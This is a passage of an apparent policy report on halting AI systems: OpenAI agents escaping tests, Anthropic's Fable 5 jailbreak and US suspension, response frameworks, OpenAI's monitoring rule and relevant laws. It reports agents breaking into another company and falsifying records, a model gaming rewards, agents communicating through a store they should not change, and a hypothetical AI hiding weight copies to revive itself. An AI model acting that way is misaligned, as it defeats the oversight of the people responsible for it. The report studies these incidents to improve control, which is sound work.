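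### The Medicare portal, Anthropic's breaches and a contractor's tests

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Notice took much longer in the case of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

Those twelve weeks consist of two delays. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access, which is a failure of monitoring. It then took between ten and forty days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better detection would not shorten the second delay, because the company already knew. Until a portal's operator hears of an intrusion, it has no particular reason to check its records or change its credentials. A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer first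 suspects access to someone else's system would address the second delay.

OpenAI was not alone. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April, roughly three months or more before the disclosure. Monitoring an agent's conduct would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the people watching believe the agent is attacking a practice target, and it can behave exactly as the test intends while harming a real organisation. An independent check on which addresses the agent was contacting might reveal the mistake.

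In the tests for Meta and Google where incidents occurred, a contractor, Irregular, operated the models instead of their developers. This is closer to the usual division between deployer and developer than anything at OpenAI. The contractor controls the test environment and is the first to see that something has gone wrong. The developer knows the model and may be running it in other tests at the same time. If the contractor stops its test, the others keep running, and the developer can't act on them until somebody tells it about the problem.

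The contractor also has a commercial reason to delay reporting a failed containment, since it would have to tell a client that its test environment leaked. A contract can reduce the temptation to delay by setting a deadline for notice and requiring the contractor to warn outside victims directly, without waiting for the client's approval.

### From developers' tests to customers' systems

The Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened during tests, so none involved a customer losing control of an agent and a developer stepping in. The tests differ from ordinary use in ways that have opposing effects.

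Testers often remove safeguards and give agents tasks that invite attacks, which makes an escape more likely than at an ordinary business such as a joinery. OpenAI maintains that the monitoring it applies to customers' systems would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but no outsider has confirmed this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

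Responding to an escape, however, should be easier in a test than in a customer's business, because stopping a test doesn't interrupt a paying user's work or a hospital's operations. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the test environment. On 27 June its on-call staff could see which test was responsible and roughly what its agents were doing, but they still advised against a stop. By contrast, the engineer on duty at the joinery firm's developer would see only a list of purchase requests.

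## The United States order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

The people who could stop OpenAI's tests worked for OpenAI. In June 2026, by contrast, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models that the company wanted to keep in use, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. This is the clearest case so far of a government overriding a developer, but no deployer had lost control of an AI system. Officials acted because researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, which might have let people misuse it for cyberattacks. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can get a hosted model withdrawn, but not of whether such an order would stop an agent already doing damage.

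Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

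### A day of phone calls

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose if the model became unavailable. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

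| Friday, 12 June (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Afternoon | Amodei argues his case in calls with senior officials |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 9:59 p.m. | A user's test program loses access to Fable 5 |

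The 90-minute deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived, so it applied to a request and not to the legal order. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) and Axios both attribute the report of the deadline to a source on Anthropic's side.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the calls went. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports officials' complaint that Amodei was at first unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the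 first call included no details of the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Both accounts could be partly true. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), another version of Cai and Haslett's report, says Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could reasonably call this a refusal, while Anthropic could call it a request for evidence. The government did seek the company's cooperation first, as Deeks's test would require, but according to Anthropic it left out the description of the threat.

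Anthropic cut off the user in the table less than five hours after the letter arrived. OpenAI took ten days to shut down every version of its research model. Anthropic also had to involve other companies. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled the service and obeyed.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

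The government argued that the jailbreak removed the barrier between a consumer product and a powerful hacking tool. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. According to Cai and Haslett, officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

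If foreign attackers could already use the jailbreak, every hour spent arguing would give them more time to use it. An export lawyer in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive and calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, with the technical merits to be considered later.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected somebody eventually would. It argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow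 jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems need to ask.

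The benefit of withdrawing a model depends on how much damage attackers could still do with other models. Suppose that a needless withdrawal would cost $200 million, and that a dangerous jailbreak would lead to $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented). If attackers could do this damage only with Fable 5, withdrawing it would be justified if the probability that the jailbreak was dangerous was above about 2%. If they could do 99% of the damage with other models, the withdrawal would prevent only $100 million of it, and the threshold would rise to about 67%.

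The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. The government may have known more than it disclosed, and it had reason to ask whether the same technique would work on more serious targets. These concerns could have justified a pause of a day or two while engineers checked, but it is harder to see how they justified keeping Fable 5 offline for more than 18 days.

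### Whether Commerce had the authority

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported the wording from a copy. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access to it, but did not explain why. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

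Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that the order cited. One covers technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company and takes effect without the public consultation a new regulation would require.

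Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote before the wording became public and considered the authority plausible, depending on what Commerce was trying to control:

- The model's weights fit export law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
- Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.
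- Access to the running model is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software.

The letter turned out to cover access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which Commerce said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Commerce might reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers and so copy some of its abilities. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat the possibility of such laborious copying as a release of the technology.

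The provisions are public, but the reasoning for applying them to these two models is not. The letter did not explain which military use Commerce feared, or why a rule about particular countries justified restrictions on citizens of every country. It also did not include the technical evaluation behind the decision.

The missing reasons mattered more because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government had published no criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether it would have treated a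 competitor the same way. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models.

### Why the selective stop failed

The order was formally a selective stop, since it would have allowed Americans to keep using both models. But applying it selectively required Anthropic to know every user's nationality immediately, which it had no reliable way to check. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the company does not collect this information, partly to protect users' privacy. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that restricting them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

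Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. Even with a perfect list, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital in Britain lost the model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it cut off allies who needed the models for cyber defence (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

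The order was selective in one way that did work. It named two models, so Anthropic could leave all its others running.

### What customers lost

Simon Willison, a software developer, had written a program that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. In the log he published, the 36th greeting received a friendly answer, and the 37th received an error message that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8, and linked to Anthropic's explanation (Willison, 2026). The passengers at Holland Park had no comparable notice of what had happened or what to do next.

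Switching could be harder for businesses. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, customer systems and autonomous agents that called either model automatically. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5.

The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, which sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, that the model was integral to its platform, and that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was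 withdrawn, so few customers can have come to depend on it heavily. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would probably do far more damage, but the June case can't be used to estimate how much.

### Review and restart

The letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but no expiry date or conditions for lifting the controls. Officials publicly gave two different conditions, and Anthropic could act on only the second. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

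On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce what evidence it had used, whether other models had the same abilities and who would decide on restoring access. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested answers by 26 June. Neither the letter nor Legion's lawsuit suspended the order, and Commerce, which had issued it, also decided when to end it.

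Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This made sense because the letter listed the organisations that could use it, and Anthropic could check a customer against a list much more easily than it could determine the nationality of millions of people.

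Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government had used a dispute over one jailbreak to obtain commitments that also covered future models. Anthropic offered government testers expanded access before release and said it wanted binding rules for the whole industry.

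The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, specialists in the department that imposed the controls thought well of the safeguards in place on 12 June.

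The classifier blocks a type of request, whoever makes it, and leaves the rest of the model available, which the order could not do. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, so some Fable 5 users asking for help with ordinary debugging now get answers from Opus 4.8.

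## Response plans and the arrangements companies have made

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, nobody had agreed beforehand on the conditions for restoring them. Since 2023, researchers have written plans that would settle such questions before an incident. AI companies have also built ways to stop their own models and, in OpenAI's case, a customer's agent. But the researchers' plans are mostly for catastrophes, and OpenAI's strictest rule is for its own training and testing, so neither covers a small firm that has lost control of an agent.

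### Deployment corrections

The term comes from *Deployment Corrections*, a September 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They argued that pre-release testing would miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, so a developer would need ways to restrict a model already in use. They sorted these restrictions, or corrections, into five groups. The last column applies each to the joinery firm.

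| What the developer restricts | Examples from the framework | What it could mean for the joinery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | The developer suspends the firm's account |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests or tool calls | The agent gets ten requests an hour |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, or limit the model's autonomy | A filter blocks any order above 100 items |
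| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or limit access to tools | The agent can draft orders but not send them |
| Everything | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | The firm and every other customer lose the model |

A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case from the framework, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It caps requests from everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's safeguards and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers exempting approved customers here too, but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts. Exempting hospitals makes stopping a model less harmful, but it also gives attackers a reason to target them.

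The framework has four stages, which its authors adapted from an American government guide to computer security incidents:

1. In preparation, the developer chooses its triggers, decides who may act and agrees on fallbacks with its customers.
2. In monitoring, it watches for the triggers, separates real incidents from false alarms and passes serious ones to the people who can decide.
3. In execution, it alerts authorities and customers, contains the harm and works on the cause.
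4. In recovery, it tests the repair, restores service and studies what went wrong.

The paper recommends making a single team responsible for the whole process, probably a security centre staffed day and night. Its third hypothetical case illustrates why. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. Complaints exceed a preset limit, and the system automatically cuts off access for everyone except essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team later finds that the model itself caused the problem by taking computing power from other users' requests. An invented case can't show that the plan would work in practice, but the paper is right to give someone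 who is awake the authority to act alone.

For restarts, they suggest learning from the COVID-19 vaccine trials. A company could pause its trial when a participant fell ill, but an independent safety board then investigated and recommended whether to resume. Regulators reviewed that recommendation, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. This process is slow, but it keeps the decision to restart away from a company that is losing money every day of the pause. It would also have put someone other than the Commerce Department in charge of reviewing the June order.

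The framework covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the user, controls access. It excludes open-weight models, for which it calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable". It is intended for catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths, but its measures work at any scale because suspending an account takes the same control whatever its owner is using the model for.

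### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommended that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

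In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues tried to fill this gap with eight criteria, which include the rules on patterns and immediate escalation described earlier. The criteria form a sequence of gates. The first two test whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies. Later gates test how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a fault that others share. An incident ends up in one of three categories: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help; or "discard".

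Of the ten incidents they tried, five were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. An autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy, which they classed as loss of control, produced only an alert, as did a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. One of the criteria calls for immediate escalation, but only when the developer has lost control. This is reasonable for deciding when governments should coordinate, but it leaves out the first step, in which the deployer escalates to the developer. The joinery firm's incident would probably be discarded, because the developer still controls the model and the harm is small. It might become an alert if the same fault threatened other firms.

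Gomez and colleagues also found that a trigger depends on people agreeing on what they are measuring and on someone having the data. European rules for financial firms meet both conditions by using figures a bank can look up, such as whether a computer failure affected more than 10% of its users or lasted over 24 hours. The joinery firm's developer can count the agent's requests but not the unwanted orders, so it could not use a threshold based on unwanted orders.

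Their method also comes closer to a rehearsal than anything else in these plans. They adapted it from the tabletop exercises that security teams use, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. This can expose a badly worded rule, but it can't show whether an engineer will answer the phone. The developer could easily test that by having an employee call its emergency line late one Saturday, pose as a customer without a password, and time how long it takes to get a test account suspended.

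### Accidents and adversaries

The right response may also depend on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately undermines human control. He matches each type with measures in three classes of severity.

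| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: planned escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic cut-offs, isolation, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI tools to counter it |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network, emergency control of computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
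| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher reasons that an accident ends once something breaks the connection between the systems, so a circuit breaker can act automatically and reset quickly. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. But an adversary adapts, so measures against one should stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He imagines a system that hides copies of its weights on people's own devices, along with a small program that reads the news and revives the system once the emergency measures are relaxed.

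It is hard to know which column to use. OpenAI's agents in July broke into another company and falsified records, which looks adversarial, but outside investigators concluded weeks later that they were mainly trying to understand how a test was scored. Nobody on duty could have known this on the first night. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and says the response should still work when both are poor. That seems too hopeful, because if responders mistake an adversary for an accident, a quick reset lets it loose again. OpenAI's restart on 7 July was much like resetting a circuit breaker, and its agents were back on the internet within about a day. While the diagnosis is uncertain, responders would do better to stop the system as quickly as they would after an accident and restart it as cautiously as they would with an adversary.

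Gruetzemacher also wants extremely high confidence before anyone takes a Class 2 measure. Under the stopping rule, a much lower probability can be enough. Suppose that shutting down a region's power would cost $10 billion whether or not it was necessary, and that a real loss of control would otherwise cost $30 billion (both figures are invented). The shutdown would save $20 billion if the threat was real and waste $10 billion if it wasn't, so it would be justified at any probability above one third, and a government that waited for near certainty would wait too long. His caution makes more sense as a safeguard against bad estimates, since nobody has experience of such an event and an official could easily persuade himself that the $30 billion estimate was right.

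The joinery firm lies outside his framework, which covers only catastrophic cases.

### Reducing what there is to stop

An agent with less access is easier to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, whose severity scale appeared earlier, build their playbook mainly around limits that a deployer can set in advance. They ask where the system will run and for what purpose, what resources it can reach, and which it has permission to use. For the joinery firm, they would ask whether an agent that reorders hinges needs credit with every supplier. If it could buy from only three, and needed approval for orders above $500, the owner would have three suppliers to call on Saturday night and less to undo on Monday.

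Stix and colleagues prefer such limits on access partly because researchers can set them without knowing which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, which isn't yet understood. But they expect companies to loosen the limits over time, because an agent that can do more is worth more. They also point out that systems would still malfunction even if researchers could give them the right goals. They therefore also call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect.

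### Stopping at several points

Perez thinks no single company's plan can be enough to stop an agent. He identifies six points where someone could interrupt one: the model's output, the connections to its tools, the server running the harness, the servers running the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. He proposes that the law require whoever controls each point to maintain a way to stop the agent there, and to use it when ordered. The Hugging Face incident suggested a seventh point, the channel agents use to communicate. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

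The August 2026 advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre fits this approach. It covers network access as well as agents' links to their models, so a developer that can only withdraw its model would have only part of what an emergency might require.

*Deployment Corrections*, by contrast, gives the developer the central role and treats compute hosts and others as partners. This is easier to arrange, because a developer can write its plan alone and put the terms in its contracts. Perez is right that one company often can't stop everything, but each additional company is another that might not respond promptly. Suppose three companies each have a 90% chance of responding promptly, independently of one another. If all three must act to stop the harm, the response works about 73% of the time. If any one of them can stop the worst of the harm alone, it works 99.9% of the time. A good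 plan would therefore start with steps that are each enough to stop the worst of the harm, and leave the rest for later.

For the joinery firm, one such step would be to freeze every supplier login at once, if it had kept them in a single password store. Someone could then copy the logs, stop the harness and suspend access to the model.

Perez also plans for failed attempts to stop an agent. Agents that control physical equipment should come with a manual control that anyone nearby can use without a password. Institutions should keep essential records offline and practise restoring them, and individuals should be entitled to keep copies of their medical and financial records out of agents' reach. The supervising authority would need a plan for working without the AI systems it might have to stop. *Deployment Corrections* suggests different fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software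 or human operators, and leaves the developer and its customers to agree on them. That might suit a joinery, where the owner can take over with a phone and an order book. But patients have no say in what a hospital agrees with its developer, which is a good reason for Perez to want a legal duty there.

### What companies' safety frameworks promise

Perez examined the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with a more general standard from Microsoft. He concluded that none of them requires the company to build a way to stop a model that is already running.

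By his account, the three frontier frameworks deal with earlier decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) sets out three scenarios about competitors, and in two of them the company promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, the company responds to an unacceptable risk by deciding before release to withhold the model. In its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Under the same framework, OpenAI tries to contain a misaligned model by restricting the model's permissions so that it has no way to do harm.

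Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer. It requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each would take to reach every place the system runs. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for some purpose, they must fix it, stop offering it for that purpose or discontinue it. Perez objects that these rules assume the company already has the means to take these steps. This is a little harsh, since a team that has to state how long a rollback takes will quickly find out if it can't do one.

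His claim therefore seems right about the three frontier frameworks, but those frameworks don't cover everything companies have promised or done. Signatories of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, including one already in use. Companies also do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the June order. In August, it disclosed that it had rolled back the training of one model in February, after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and had frozen some training environments in April.

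The frameworks make no promise that others can rely on. Anthropic made both of those decisions without telling the public at the time, and could have decided otherwise. The frameworks don't require a developer to answer if the joinery firm's owner calls at eleven on a Saturday night.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted the most specific stopping procedure that a developer has described. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the preceding events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research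 teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let a test continue because nothing had convinced them it needed to stop. A highest-priority alert would now have required them to show that nothing was wrong, which they couldn't have done. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and the rule would have cut this to half an hour.

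The rule suits research, where a needless pause does little harm. It could be dangerous in a hospital, because staff who were still unsure after 30 minutes would have to stop the system that sorts emergency patients, even if the alarm was probably false. The announcement does not say whether responders would pause a paying customer's work on the same terms. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, so extending it to every customer would be expensive.

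Half an hour is also a long time in a fast incident. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting something, so a pause could come an hour after the first detection. By then, an agent taking 30 actions a minute would have taken 1,800. At the payments company, where harm starts at $10,000 and doubles every 20 minutes, the total would reach $80,000.

The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The company's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the human delay, and milder responses for lesser ones. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for his most severe class of incident, because a false alarm would be so destructive. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI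 would be stopping its own AI systems and he is writing about a country's power supply. Whether a stop should be automatic depends more on how much damage a mistaken stop would do than on how bad the incident is.

OpenAI has also restarted systems in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed projects one at a time and let each resume once it was secure enough. In mid-August, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to better-isolated environments, and safety research had priority. The pause was selective and had real conditions for restarting, although OpenAI both set those conditions and judged whether its projects met them.

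### How a developer can stop a customer's agent

OpenAI also runs a system for its customers that can stop an agent without waiting for the deployer to notice a problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, says the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the consequences matter, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system misses some problems and flags some legitimate work.

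The system's capabilities depend on how the harness connects to the model. OpenAI offers two main interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions, and only some ways of using Responses allow an automatic stop.

| How the harness connects | Does this system monitor the agent? | Can it stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, using one of three methods that let OpenAI link successive requests | Yes | Yes |
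| Responses, using none of those methods | Yes, and it can send alerts to the deployer | No |
| Chat Completions | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

The contractor who built the joinery firm's agent may have chosen an interface years earlier for reasons unrelated to emergencies, such as already knowing how to use it. His choice could now determine whether OpenAI can stop the agent automatically.

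When the system stops a conversation, the harness receives an error message. The guide tells customers to halt all actions in that conversation, keep their records and show the problem to whoever is responsible for the task. It warns them not to retry automatically, but a carelessly written harness might do so anyway, and perhaps start a new conversation that the system doesn't recognise as a continuation. Stopping a conversation does not undo earlier actions, and there is no general way to resume it. OpenAI cautions that a notice of a successful block does not prove that the agent has stopped, so customers should check their own records.

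A developer needs the right to intervene as well as the technical means, which the guide covers. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to establish that right in their contracts, require safety-critical customers to have a fallback, and agree on refund terms in advance. It also recommends exceptions to guarantees of continuous service. A developer that promises 99.9% availability can be down for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Without an exception, a two-hour emergency stop would break that promise, and the developer would have a financial reason to restart too soon.

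Such clauses protect the developer if it stops an agent, but they don't require it to do so. A deployer in the joinery owner's position needs something in return, such as a phone number that somebody answers at night and a promise to act within a stated time.

### Saturday night under the most detailed plan

*Deployment Corrections* is the most detailed of the researchers' plans for who does what and in which order. Suppose the joinery firm's developer has adopted all of it, including a security team that works nights.

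The team has triggers for biological weapons, stolen weights and attempts to deceive it, but none for the case involving hinges, because its plans were meant for catastrophes. The developer could add a trigger for unusual spending, but it can't see what its customers' agents spend.

Monitoring raises no alarm because the agent's requests look like ordinary purchasing. The plan also allows reports from users, and at 11:15 the owner finds the emergency number and calls. The person who answers asks her to log in and confirm that she controls the account, but she can't because only the contractor has the password. The plan stalls here for the first time, even though the developer has a willing deployer on the phone and can suspend the account within seconds.

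The team is right to be wary of impostors, but it is weighing the risks wrongly. The firm's threshold for a justified stop is only 5%, and a caller who knows the firm's name, the contractor's name and the last four orders is far more likely than that to be genuine. If the developer had given each customer a code that could only pause the account, the caller could have read it out and avoided the argument.

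**Execution.** At 11:40, a supervisor agrees to suspend the account. The harness receives an error and sends the next request to a second developer's model, as the contractor intended for outages, so the orders continue. Under the plan, the first developer should inform government agencies and other AI companies about serious threats, but a joinery's hinge orders aren't serious enough to qualify, and the developer doesn't know which company the harness has switched to. Only the suppliers or the company hosting the harness can now stop the orders, and neither has signed up to the plan. The owner leaves messages for the suppliers. One supplier's clerk hears the message on Sunday morning and blocks the agent's login, and the other suppliers do the same when they open on Monday. Most of the orders haven't shipped, so the suppliers can still cancel those.

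**Recovery.** The plan requires the developer to find the cause, repair the model and test it before restoring service. The team finds nothing wrong with the model. On Monday afternoon, the contractor returns from a weekend away, opens the stock file and sees that somebody entered the minimum number of hinges as 4,000 instead of 40. He corrects it and asks the developer to restore the account. The developer can't check a stock file on someone else's server, so the owner has to decide whether to restart, and she asks the contractor for the passwords before she does.

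## Who may order a stop: laws and bills

If the joinery firm's developer had refused to suspend the account, a public authority could have forced the suspension only if a law gave the authority that power, and few laws do. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. He counted three kinds of requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build the ability to halt into the system.

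The count slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that all deal with users in distress, and counting them as one would raise the share from about 18% to 25%. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the vehicle codes that let some American states take a driverless car off the road.

Some of the seven, however, would be little use to anyone trying to stop an agent. Under a California labelling law, for example, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the licensor must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The system keeps running for everyone else. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation.

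### The European Union's ladder

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a full escalation ladder. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for sorting emergency patients but not software for ordering hinges. Suppose that nurses at a hospital in an EU country notice that their sorting software keeps putting patients with chest pain at the end of the queue. With the whole Act in force, the response could go through these steps:

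| Article | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
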